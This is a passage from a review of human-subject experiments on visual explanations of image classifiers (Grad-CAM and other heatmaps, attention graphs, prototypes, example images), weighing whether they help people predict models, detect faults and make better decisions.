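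The paper reports an average of about two such groups per photograph if groups can't share any squares, and about five if they can share one. But its more detailed breakdown shows that 79% of photographs have only one group under the first rule, and 59% under the second. Heatmaps may therefore hide alternatives less often than the averages suggest.

The researchers display the alternatives in a structured attention graph. The top row shows up to three sufficient regions with the network's confidence for each. Below each region are copies with one square removed, then copies with a second square removed, and so on, each labeled with the new confidence. If removing a square makes the confidence drop sharply, the square matters in that combination.

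In the main experiment, 60 students each saw one of three types of explanation: an attention graph, a Grad-CAM heatmap, or a heatmap from a method called I-GOS. For each of ten photographs, they compared two copies with different parts covered and chose the one they thought would leave the network more confident of its original answer. Guessing would give five right answers on average.

| Explanation | Average correct out of 10 |
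|---|---|
| Structured attention graph | 8.6 |
| I-GOS heatmap | 5.4 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 5.3 |

People who saw the graphs were also less confident when they were wrong, whereas people who saw heatmaps were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. The graphs took longer to read.

This is one of the largest gains in these experiments, but the task suited the graphs unusually well. Participants had to say what would happen if parts of the photograph were covered, and the graphs show the network's confidence for many partly covered versions. Participants could also click on an answer to highlight the parts of the graph that overlapped with it. The two copies in each question were not in the graph, so participants couldn't look up the answer, but finding it took little reasoning.

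A follow-up with 40 new participants removed either the clicking or the rows below the sufficient regions. Scores fell in both cases, but the graph without clicking still did better than the heatmaps, so the advantage didn't come only from the clicking. All the questions were about the photographs that the graphs explained, so the study can't show whether people learned anything they could apply to other photographs.

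### Deciding whether a model is faulty

Developers often use heatmaps to look for faults, which is harder than answering a question about a particular feature because they may not know what to look for. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) first checked whether heatmaps contain signs of a fault. They trained a network on pictures of birds against the sky and dogs in front of bamboo. The network could separate pictures of sky from pictures of bamboo with 97% accuracy even without animals in them, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. The heatmaps did show this fault, because they marked the background.

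The heatmaps were much less useful for finding wrong labels in the training data. The heatmap for a training photograph looked much the same whether the network was trained on that photograph with the right label or the wrong one. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method.

The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling models that identify dog breeds. The testers saw photographs, predictions and heatmaps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). For a sound model, the median rating was 4 with two of the heatmap methods and 3 with the other. For a model that relied on the background, the medians were 2, 2 and 3. Testers firmly rejected models with wrong labels or a scrambled top layer, but mostly because they saw that the predictions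 were wrong.

The paper concludes that people failed to identify defective models from heatmaps. This seems too strong for the model that relied on the background. Most testers said the heatmap had not highlighted what they expected, and the rating fell by two points with two of the three methods. But some testers still recommended the model, and the study had no comparison group without heatmaps. The researchers add that people might depend less on the predictions in a subject where they can't recognize a wrong answer.

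*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports a study that added a comparison group. The 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated models that identify dog breeds on the same five-point scale. Some models relied on an irrelevant clue that the researchers had added to the training images. The researchers warned half the participants about such clues. The table gives the median ratings.

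| Shown with the prediction | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Nothing else | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores tended to reject the faulty model. Heatmaps had some effect, since people who saw them were neutral about the model, while those who saw only predictions would have recommended it. But a developer who feels neutral may well release the model. TCAV can reveal that a model relies on a clue only if someone has included that clue among the concepts.

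Heatmaps can also make a sound model look faulty. In computational tests, the researchers added a text tag to images and made heatmaps for models they had confirmed did not rely on the tag. For dog photographs, these heatmaps scored 0.73 to 0.81 in similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model relied on it.

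When the clue was a blurred background, however, none of the heatmap methods reliably revealed that a model depended on the blur, even though the researchers knew what to look for. Even a heatmap that correctly marked the background would not show that the model was relying on its blur.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most of these experiments used networks designed in 2014 or 2015, such as VGG-16, Inception V1 and ResNet-50, so their results are evidence about those networks and the heatmaps of the time. Nobody seems to have repeated the main experiments on current models, but some newer studies use similar tasks.

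*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) asked people to judge from highlighted words whether a hate-speech detector was biased, then compared their ratings with measurements of its unfairness. How well people did depended on the explanation method and on how it was drawn. With a method that removes each word in turn and records how the output changes, people detected bias better when the highlighting showed only the size of the change than when it also showed the direction. Leaving out the direction may make it easier to notice that a word referring to a particular group has a strong effect.

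Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, compared Grad-CAM with three classifiers that explain their decisions by parts of the image. One of the three, their own IsoPartFormer, processes each part of a bird separately, so a part's score can't depend on the rest of the photograph. It shows the viewer how much each part contributed, next to the same part of an example bird. In a pilot study, 33 people did two tasks with each type of explanation.

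In one task, participants saw a bird and an explanation, but not the prediction, and judged whether the model was right. Guessing would give 50%. Grad-CAM did best with 64.6%, and IsoPartFormer scored 53.4%. In the other task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the true one, so guessing would give 25%. IsoPartFormer reached 43.4% and Grad-CAM 40.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. PDiscoFormer, another classifier, scored 25.3%. In the first task, participants judged about three quarters of its predictions to be right and recognized only 24% of its errors.

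Grad-CAM therefore held up fairly well against newer explanations that show more than a location. But each person did only three trials per method in each task, and there was no control group without explanations. The part-based explanations also come from different classifiers, so some of the differences may be due to the classifiers rather than the explanations.

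## Experiments on whether more faithful explanations are better understood

Papers that introduce explanation methods usually present a higher faithfulness score as a sign of a better method. Baer and colleagues point out that this assumes readers will understand a model better if the explanation reflects it more accurately. That assumption could fail if people miss small errors in a heatmap, look at a different part of it, or learn enough from an imperfect one anyway.

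*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures the faithfulness of language models' written explanations by how much they help an observer predict the model's behaviour. An explanation that is faithful by this measure is therefore informative, at least to that observer. Researchers usually score heatmaps without an observer, so only experiments can show whether people learn more from heatmaps with better scores. Colin and colleagues found no clear link between deletion scores and usefulness, but the heatmaps they compared also differed in appearance.

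### Heatmaps with a known amount of error

Nobody knows exactly how faithful a real heatmap is, so Baer and colleagues simulated both the data and the AI. Each curve was a randomly wandering line of 200 points, with a 30-point peak or valley added at a random position. The simulated AI put curves with an added peak in class A and those with an added valley in class B. The wandering line had peaks and valleys of a similar size, so the added one was hard to find without help.

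A heatmap over the curve marked the region that supposedly decided the class. In one condition, the heatmap was in the right place. In the other three, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it overlapped the deciding feature by 85%, 70% or 55%. They added the same kind of noise and smoothing to every heatmap so that they all looked alike. Even a correct heatmap didn't reveal the answer, because it showed where the deciding feature was but not whether it was a peak or a valley.

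The 200 participants, all with degrees, each saw heatmaps with one level of overlap. They predicted the AI's answer for 20 curves, learning after each one whether they were right, and then for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Overlap with the deciding feature | Average accuracy | Named the right pattern |
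|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

A small study can miss a real difference between two groups, so Baer and colleagues ran two tests for each comparison. They tested whether accuracy was lower with the less correct heatmaps, and whether the data were enough to rule out a drop of ten percentage points or more. A ten-point drop amounts to two extra errors in 20 curves.

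| Change in overlap | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% confidence interval | Drop detected? | Drop of 10 points ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 85% | −6.6 | −14.8 to +1.7 | No | No |
| 100% to 70% | −14.6 | −22.2 to −7.0 | Yes | No |
| 100% to 55% | −16.5 | −24.0 to −9.0 | Yes | No |
| 85% to 70% | −8.1 | −14.2 to −1.9 | Yes | No |
| 70% to 55% | −1.9 | −7.0 to +3.2 | No | Yes |

The first comparison is inconclusive because the true effect of a 15% error could be zero or quite large. The last comparison showed no drop, but it is still informative because it rules out a large drop.

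Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold between 100% and 70% overlap, below which further errors make little difference. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that accuracy fell steadily until it neared the level of guessing. The first two steps lowered accuracy by similar amounts, 6.6 and 8.1 points. By 70% overlap, people were only 4.4 points above guessing, so their accuracy could hardly fall further. Testing more levels between 100% and 70%, as the researchers propose, would help settle this.

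Accuracy was surprisingly low at 70% overlap, when the heatmap still covered most of the deciding feature, possibly because a peak with one side cut off looks like a slope. The researchers note that the less correct heatmaps partly highlighted irrelevant features such as trends. They can't say whether these heatmaps were uninformative or drew people away from the right place, because no group worked without a heatmap.

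### Two groups behind one average

The 69% average for fully correct heatmaps combines the scores of people who could predict the AI well and people who were close to guessing. Of the 51 participants, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 curves right. If those 23 averaged 90%, for example, the other 28 would have averaged about 52%.

With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right. The less correct heatmaps therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, instead of making everyone slightly worse. Where the average was 69%, about half of the readers had learned almost nothing. Someone trying to improve the explanation might wrongly conclude from the average alone that most readers need a little more help.

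A faithful heatmap was not enough for these people. It showed them where to look, but they still had to work out what the highlighted regions had in common. When asked about the pattern, 23 people across the four groups described only the heatmap, with comments such as the AI "focused on the hot areas". They may not have realized that they needed to examine the curve under the colour.

Even people who made good predictions didn't always explain the AI correctly. Of the 23 who did well with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the right pattern, nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned to associate certain shapes with a class without grasping the rule, while others may have struggled to put the rule into words. These counts are approximate, because the two researchers who sorted the short written answers initially disagreed about 27 of the 200.

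People's sense of understanding was a poor indicator of whether a heatmap was correct. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. This fell to 40% at 70% overlap and 37% at 55% overlap, although hardly anyone at those two levels could predict the AI's answers. The ratings correlated with accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and the correlation was weak to moderate (0.28 to 0.43).

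### Localization scores and human accuracy

Other researchers have tested whether heatmaps from real methods are more useful when they have better scores. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 laypeople to judge whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. One set of photographs showed various objects and animals, and the other showed dog breeds. The network mislabelled about two thirds of the photographs, half of these because the researchers had made tiny changes to the images to fool it.

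Everyone saw the network's label and its confidence. Most also saw one of four aids:

- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- a heatmap from extremal perturbation, which searches for a small set of pixels that makes the network most confident
- a map of the main object, drawn by a separate program that takes no account of the network
- three training photographs of the predicted class that the network represents most similarly

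| Shown with the label and confidence | Objects and animals | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the main object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The map of the main object did about as well as Grad-CAM, although it contained no information about the network. This suggests that the task hardly depended on understanding the network. Someone who can see that a bird isn't a lorikeet can reject the label "lorikeet" whatever the heatmap shows.

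Heatmaps looked more useful when Nguyen and colleagues left out the manipulated images and weighted the rest by how often such cases occur in practice. On objects and animals, a rule that accepted the network's answer whenever its confidence was high enough was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the label and confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and those who also saw the best heatmaps 88.8%. On dog breeds, people with heatmaps did worse than the rule.

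The researchers then compared three localization scores with the share of people who judged each photograph correctly. The highest correlation, between intersection over union and accuracy with Grad-CAM on objects and animals, was 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation (0.22² ≈ 0.05). For extremal perturbation, and for both methods on dogs, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. People often answered correctly even when the heatmap barely overlapped the object.

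These correlations may be too low, because only about two people on average saw each combination of photograph and heatmap, judging by the published totals. With two viewers, accuracy on a photograph can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and it depends heavily on chance. The analysis also covered only photographs that the network had labelled correctly, so it could not show whether well-placed heatmaps help people catch errors.

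Localization is also a poor measure of faithfulness because, as *AttributionLab* (2023) notes, a network may not use the features that people would. The study by Nguyen and colleagues therefore gives good reason not to measure usefulness by localization scores, but it provides little evidence about whether faithfulness helps.

In a follow-up, 11 machine-learning researchers did a similar task with the photographs of objects and animals. The five shown Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 68% of the time, and the six shown similar photographs 77%. So expertise didn't seem to make heatmaps the better aid, though the groups were tiny.

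### When ratings, tasks and scores pick different winners

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings, tasks and computed scores for the same three methods: Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME. Each of the 166 participants, all graduates in information and communication technology, saw heatmaps from one method.

In each of 12 trials, participants studied three photographs of one class and their heatmaps. They estimated what percentage of that class the network classified correctly, then predicted whether it would be right about each of six more photographs. At the end, they rated their trust in the heatmaps and the network, and their satisfaction with the explanations.

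The table gives some of the results.

| Measure | Better if | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Error in estimated accuracy (points) | Lower | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about photographs | Lower | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion | Lower | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion | Higher | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
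| Energy-based pointing game | Higher | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The ratings did not differ significantly. Grad-CAM led to the best estimates of the network's accuracy, but by only two or three points. It also led to fewer wrong predictions than LIME, but its lead over guided backpropagation on that task was not significant. Guided backpropagation came first on four of the seven computed measures.

That last result is better evidence about the measures than about readers. Guided backpropagation failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomization tests. If the method that scores best on deletion barely depends on what the network has learned, deletion is probably a poor measure of that method's faithfulness. People's better performance with Grad-CAM would then not be evidence against the value of faithful explanations.

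Kares and colleagues suggest that guided backpropagation may suit audits and other work where faithfulness matters most, although they call the evidence inconclusive. The randomization results are a strong reason not to follow this suggestion.

They also tested, within each method, whether each measure was associated with people's estimates. Twelve of the 21 tests were significant, but only five of those were in the expected direction. For example, better deletion scores went with better estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME, while better insertion scores went with worse estimates for LIME.

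These associations are less reliable than they look, because the study used only 12 classes. Each measure had one average value per class and method. The analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between classes, so one or two unusual classes could have produced an association. For instance, someone who guessed 80% every time would seem well informed about any class on which the network's accuracy was close to 80%, regardless of the heatmaps.

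Grad-CAM's advantage may also come from how its heatmaps looked. The photograph was clearly visible behind Grad-CAM's heatmaps, faint behind LIME's, and absent from guided backpropagation's. The original photographs were directly above the heatmaps, but people still had to match the two by eye. Kares and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain their result.

Other researchers have also found that computed scores poorly predict which explanations help people. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) reports that such scores did not rank methods consistently or reflect how useful the explanations were. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion.

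### Wrong explanations in bird identification

*The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of plainly wrong explanations. The explanations were written descriptions or example photographs, not heatmaps. The 136 participants first identified a bird by themselves, then saw the AI's answer with an explanation and answered again.

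Each person saw 12 birds, three for every combination of a right or wrong AI answer and a correct or incorrect explanation. The researchers selected the incorrect explanations from real outputs. A description was incorrect if it didn't fit the species the AI had named. Example photographs were incorrect if at least two of the three showed other species. In one case, the AI correctly identified a Nashville warbler, but the three examples showed a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart.

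A short test divided participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. Incorrect explanations lowered the non-experts' final accuracy from 48.8% to 42.9% with descriptions, and from 49.3% to 36.7% with photographs. The AI alone was right half the time, and experts did better than that with both correct and incorrect explanations.

Correct explanations could also do harm. When an expert's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, experts kept their own answer 57% of the time if the example photographs were incorrect, but only 29% of the time if the photographs were correct. Three matching photographs of the wrong species apparently made the AI's mistake more convincing.

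However, "correct" in this experiment meant that the explanation fitted the AI's answer, not that it was faithful to how the AI worked. The example photographs were the training images most similar to the photograph being identified, based on the features the AI used. In one case, the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler, and all three examples showed Tennessee warblers. Morrison and colleagues counted this explanation as incorrect, but it may have reflected the AI's features accurately, and it gave the viewer a useful hint that the answer was wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence about explanations that contradict an answer than about unfaithful ones.

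Baer and colleagues describe an experiment on architectural styles in which incorrect written explanations made people worse at the task even after the AI stopped helping them. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) reports that highlighting made no difference to performance overall, but that its effect depended strongly on whether the AI and its highlights were accurate.

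### What the different designs can establish

Studies that compare existing methods can't isolate the effect of faithfulness, because the methods differ in several ways. If people do better with one of them, the reason could be its faithfulness, its simplicity or the way it is drawn. A confusing picture could also hide a real benefit of faithfulness. And when a study uses photographs, people can often answer from their own knowledge without relying on the explanation.

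Baer and colleagues avoided these problems by changing only the position of the heatmap, so their study is the best evidence that faithfulness can affect understanding. But the task was very artificial. The simulated AI used one simple rule and was never wrong, whereas real models combine many clues and make mistakes. The only error in the heatmaps was a sideways shift. A real heatmap might instead mark the right region too faintly or scatter high scores across the whole input, and people may find such errors easier or harder to cope with.

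Also, no one knows how the overlap in this experiment relates to the scores in method papers. If a paper reports that a new method improves the deletion area from 0.45 to 0.40, we can't tell whether that is comparable to increasing the overlap from 85% to 100% or to a much smaller increase.

Running such experiments for every new method would be expensive, and some researchers have replaced the participants with language models, which read the explanations and predict the explained model's output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these language models can make their predictions without using the explanation. A language model that can already guess the output may score well even if the explanation is useless, so a good score wouldn't show that a person could learn anything from the explanation.

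### Why faithfulness should remain a requirement

Even if faithful heatmaps often fail to help readers, heatmaps shouldn't be chosen only by how well people perform with them, because a heatmap can help with a task without describing the model. For example, a heatmap that always marked a bird's most distinctive feathers might help people identify birds, even if the model relied on the branches behind them. If the branches then led the model to make a mistake, the heatmap wouldn't show why. Baer and colleagues' experiment couldn't include this situation because their AI always followed the true rule. They suggest that future studies vary the correctness of the AI and of the explanation separately.

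An unfaithful explanation is useless for some purposes, however well people understand it. Adebayo and colleagues give the examples of debugging a model and finding unusual cases in its data. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that an unfaithful explanation may also lead users to distrust a good model and doubt outputs that would have helped them.

People affected by a decision may also be owed the true reasons for it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines adverse action notices, in which lenders give their reasons for decisions such as refusing credit. It uses a procedure for generating these notices that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed. Suppose a notice gives low income as the reason for a refusal, when the model refused the applicant because of their debts. A comprehension test would not reveal the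 error, because the applicant could understand the notice perfectly. They might then spend a year trying to earn more, only to be refused again.

The paper also argues that "faithful" should be defined more exactly for each setting, based on what the explanation is supposed to explain, the rules on disclosure and the purpose of disclosing it. A faithfulness score chosen only because it is common in research papers may not suit any of these.

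Faithfulness needs to be measured separately from an explanation's other good qualities. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested methods of training image models so that their explanations mark the evidence people consider relevant. One method made models rely less on misleading shortcuts but lowered the measured fidelity of their explanations.

These arguments support faithfulness as a minimum standard, but not ranking methods by small differences in score. If two methods pass the randomization tests, a slightly better deletion score is a weak reason to prefer one, and testing both with the intended readers would be more informative.

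## Experiments on whether explanation pictures improve decisions

A doctor reading a scan wants to know whether the patient is ill, so an explanation of the model is useful only if it leads to better diagnoses. Most of the experiments described so far tested other things, such as whether people could predict the model's output. To test whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers ask people to make judgments about the world, such as diagnoses, with a model's help, and compare how well they do with and without the explanation.

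An experiment can compare the decisions people make with an explanation to those they make alone or with only the model's output. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. Many studies leave out a third comparison, with the model deciding by itself. A person and a model have *complementary performance* if together they do better than either would alone.

### Estimating the fat in a meal

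The experiment in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) allowed all three comparisons. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients. Most participants received recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time.

| What participants saw with the photograph | People | Correct answers |
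|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 18 | 46% |
| The AI's recommendation | 19 | 68% |
| The recommendation and an explanation | 65 | 74% |

Explanations raised scores by six percentage points, but anyone who had accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%. The gain is also less certain than the reported p-value of 0.02 suggests. Judging from the published statistics, the analysis counted every answer separately, as if the 19 people who saw only recommendations were 456 different people.

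The researchers mainly wanted to know whether easier tests predict how well people will make real decisions. They used two kinds of explanation, neither of them a heatmap. One showed four photographs of meals that the AI treated as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognized. In a separate experiment, 183 people saw the same kinds of explanation but were told the fat content and had to predict the AI's answer.

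| Measure | Predicting: similar meals | Predicting: ingredients | Deciding: similar meals | Deciding: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this kind | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI made a mistake | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People predicting the AI's answers preferred the photographs, while those making decisions preferred the ingredients. But when the AI was wrong, the photographs helped decision-makers more. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the photographs it offered as similar made the mistake easy to see.

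Accuracy on the prediction task did not reveal this advantage. People doing that task preferred the better explanation, though this may be a coincidence, while people making decisions preferred the one that helped them less. Buçinca and colleagues think that predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making a decision can skip it. When they asked 11 other people to make the decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the photographs, perhaps because talking made them pay more attention.

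A prediction task can also fail to test what decision-makers need to know. Liao and colleagues suggest testing whether people can tell from an explanation when the model's output is uncertain, since that is when they should hesitate to follow it.

### Müller's review of 68 heatmap studies

The broadest evidence about heatmaps comes from Müller's review of 68 studies in 52 publications from 2016 to early 2024. It covers only effects on performance, such as accuracy, speed and agreement with the AI, and leaves out ratings of trust or satisfaction. Of the 68 studies, 47 included a baseline without explanations.

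| Effect of heatmaps compared with no explanation | Studies | Share of the 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Some benefit | 26 | 55.3% |
| No effect | 33 | 70.2% |
| Some cost | 14 | 29.8% |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study can belong in several rows. If heatmaps helped people with one set of images, made no difference with another and slowed everyone down, the study would count in all three rows. The table therefore doesn't mean that heatmaps help 55.3% of the time. Müller warns against reading much into the percentages because they count every study in which an effect occurred, however small or inconsistent it was.

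The results depended heavily on the task. Most of the benefits came from tasks about the AI, especially detecting that it relied on an irrelevant clue. Heatmaps rarely helped in tasks about the image itself. They didn't improve estimates of people's ages from photographs of faces or help experts identify mines in sonar images. Two studies did report benefits for classifying images, but both compared the results with chance, a very weak baseline.

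Müller's explanation is that a heatmap can help only if the hard part is knowing where to look. Someone guessing a person's age already knows to look for wrinkles, but not how to estimate an age from them. Location matters a great deal in chess, and experienced players chose better moves with one type of heatmap. They chose worse moves with two other types, because these highlighted too few or too many squares. People who saw heatmaps while learning to distinguish similar classes also did better on a later test.

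The effect of heatmaps also depended on whether the AI was right. In tasks about the AI, they were mostly useful when it was wrong, because they could reveal that it was relying on the wrong part of the image. In tasks about the image, they helped only when the AI was right, because a heatmap can then direct people to the decisive feature. A heatmap for a wrong answer may direct them to something irrelevant.

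The choice of heatmap method affected the results in 52.9% of the studies, more than any other factor, but this does not prove that it matters most. Most of the studies (79.4%) varied the explanation method, while few gave people more than one task, so most could not have found that the task mattered. Many of the clearest differences between methods also came from an unusual task, in which people saw only the highlighted fragments of an image and had to say what it showed. In other tasks, even badly distorted heatmaps often did no harm. People guessing ages, for example, did about as well with distorted heatmaps as with normal ones, presumably because neither helped them much.

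The results also depended on what researchers compared heatmaps with. Adding heatmaps to a display of the AI's confidence helped in some studies but not in others. Ordinary heatmaps did worse in 76% of the 25 studies that compared them with an extended heatmap or another kind of explanation. Researchers often run such studies to promote a new method, so this figure probably exaggerates the weakness of heatmaps.

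These conclusions come from comparing studies that differ in many ways and are often weak. Only 52.9% reported a statistical analysis of how people performed. Laypeople took part in at least 61.8%, and another 16.2% gave no information about their participants. Experts in the subject of the images took part in 8.8%. About half of the publications were papers about a new technique with a user study added. Müller did not exclude studies for poor quality, so some of the reported benefits may be due to chance, and some studies that found no effect may have been too small to detect one.

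### Choosing between right and wrong answers

To benefit from a model that makes mistakes, people have to know when to reject its answer. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested whether explanations help with this. They ran 19 experiments with 50 people each, using four kinds of explanation:

- **Grad-CAM** heatmaps.
- **BagNet**, a classifier that adds up evidence from small patches of the image. Its heatmaps show the values it adds.
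- **ProtoPNet**, a classifier that matches parts of a photograph to prototypes, which are small pieces of training photographs.
- **ProtoTree**, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree and checks whether each one is present.

In the *agreement* task, participants saw one of the model's answers with its explanation and judged whether the answer was correct. In the *distinction* task, they saw explanations for four possible answers and chose the one they thought was right, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The researchers hid the class names to stop participants from using their own knowledge. The table shows the results for photographs of birds.

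| Result | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the model's correct answers | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Accepted its wrong answers | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Chose the right answer out of four when the model was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Chose the right answer out of four when the model was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

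People accepted more than half of the model's wrong answers with every explanation method. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to believe a model even when it is wrong. That may be true, but the experiment can't show it because nobody did the task without an explanation. People might lean towards "correct" whenever someone asks them to judge an answer. The researchers left out a condition without explanations because the class names were hidden, so participants would have had no basis for judging the answers.

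In one task, people who saw a single Grad-CAM heatmap accepted the model's correct answers only five percentage points more often than its wrong ones. In the other, people compared heatmaps for four answers and picked the right one 71.2% of the time when the model was also right. Seeing the alternatives may have made a weak heatmap easier to recognize. But people did little better than guessing when the model was wrong, which is when they most needed help.

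Even a heatmap that shows the model's calculation directly can be hard to use. BagNet chooses the class with the most evidence, so participants could predict its answer by finding the reddest of the four heatmaps. When BagNet identified the bird correctly, participants predicted its answer only 50.4% of the time.

The results for the two prototype methods are harder to interpret because the researchers heavily simplified the methods. ProtoTree had 511 decision points, and participants made only the last two decisions. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE sorts the prototypes by class and hides how strongly each one responded, which is not how many of these classifiers work. It also argues that people's finely graded ratings of vague qualities are unreliable. These objections to using HIVE to rank prototype methods are reasonable, but they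 don't affect the results for Grad-CAM.

### Matching hotel rooms and naming leaves

People in the HIVE study had little to go on except the explanation, but in most real tasks they can also look at the evidence themselves. *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching* (Wazzan, Wright and colleagues, 2025) studied TraffickCam, a search engine that helps investigators of human trafficking identify hotel rooms in photographs. It returns similar photographs from a large database, and the user decides which of them show the same hotel. For any result, half of the 54 participants could also open a heatmap showing which areas of the two photographs the system rated most alike.

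Each person worked on two easy searches and two hard ones and submitted a ranked list of hotels. A list scored 1 if the right hotel was first, 0.5 if it was second, and 0 if it was missing.

| Measure | Easy, no heatmaps | Easy, heatmaps | Hard, no heatmaps | Hard, heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Time (seconds) | 98 | 119 | 162 | 180 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 4.29 | 4.36 | 3.28 | 3.03 |

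None of the differences between the two groups was significant. The easy searches couldn't have shown a benefit, because almost everyone got them right. For the hard ones, a small benefit remains possible, since the final analysis included only 45 people. Wazzan and colleagues left out seven others who never opened a heatmap. Leaving them out could have favoured the heatmaps, because people who try every available tool may also search more carefully.

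The researchers also compared participants by whether they could explain beforehand how image search works. Those who could scored higher on the hard searches but opened heatmaps about half as often as those who couldn't. Several of the more knowledgeable participants used heatmaps only to confirm a match they had already found. Having heatmaps available made this group less confident but no less accurate.

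The heatmaps may have added little because people could already compare headboards, lamps and carpets by eye. In one pair of photographs, the heatmap marked the decorative scarves on the two beds as the strongest similarity, but their stripes differed. The heatmap correctly showed the source of the system's error, but a careful user would have checked the scarves anyway.

Pictures helped much more in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2020). In this experiment, 33 staff members of a US research laboratory decided whether to accept a classifier's identification of a leaf's species. Few people can identify these species unaided. The classifier was right for 20 of the 27 leaves in each condition (74%).

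The explanations were leaves from the training data, chosen to show which leaves the classifier treated as similar and where the boundaries between species lay. Participants saw these leaves as photographs or as *rose charts*, circular charts with a petal for each measured feature. The leaves were arranged in a grid, a tree or a network. In the baseline condition, participants saw only the new leaf and the classifier's answer.

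Every kind of explanation improved decisions. Yang and colleagues report, for instance, that the share of good decisions rose by 0.84 standard deviations and over-reliance fell by 1.01. With photographs, people made almost no mistakes, so they did much better than the classifier. Whether an explanation used photographs or rose charts mattered far more than its layout, and photographs did better by up to 1.90 standard deviations.

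Rose charts matched the classifier's reasoning more closely because they showed the features it used, but the photographs were easier to compare with the new leaf. The photographs may have worked more as a field guide than as an explanation of the classifier. If the classifier labelled a leaf "hazel", people could look at the hazel photographs and judge for themselves. A baseline group with ordinary reference pictures of each species would have shown whether the classifier's choice of examples mattered. Participants also learned after each decision whether the classifier had been right, feedback that doctors and investigators seldom get.

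### Medical images

Doctors are trained to check a model's answer, but it can still mislead them. In 2019, Sayres and colleagues tested integrated gradients heatmaps with eye specialists grading diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina. According to *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, the specialists graded more accurately with the model's predictions and heatmaps than without help. Grading took longer at first but became faster with practice. Müller notes similar improvements without the heatmaps, so much of the benefit may have come from the predictions.

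Accuracy fell for patients without the disease because the specialists saw signs of disease in healthy eyes. A heatmap may encourage this because its highest values have to be somewhere, even in a healthy eye, and a doctor who looks hard enough at a highlighted spot may see a problem.

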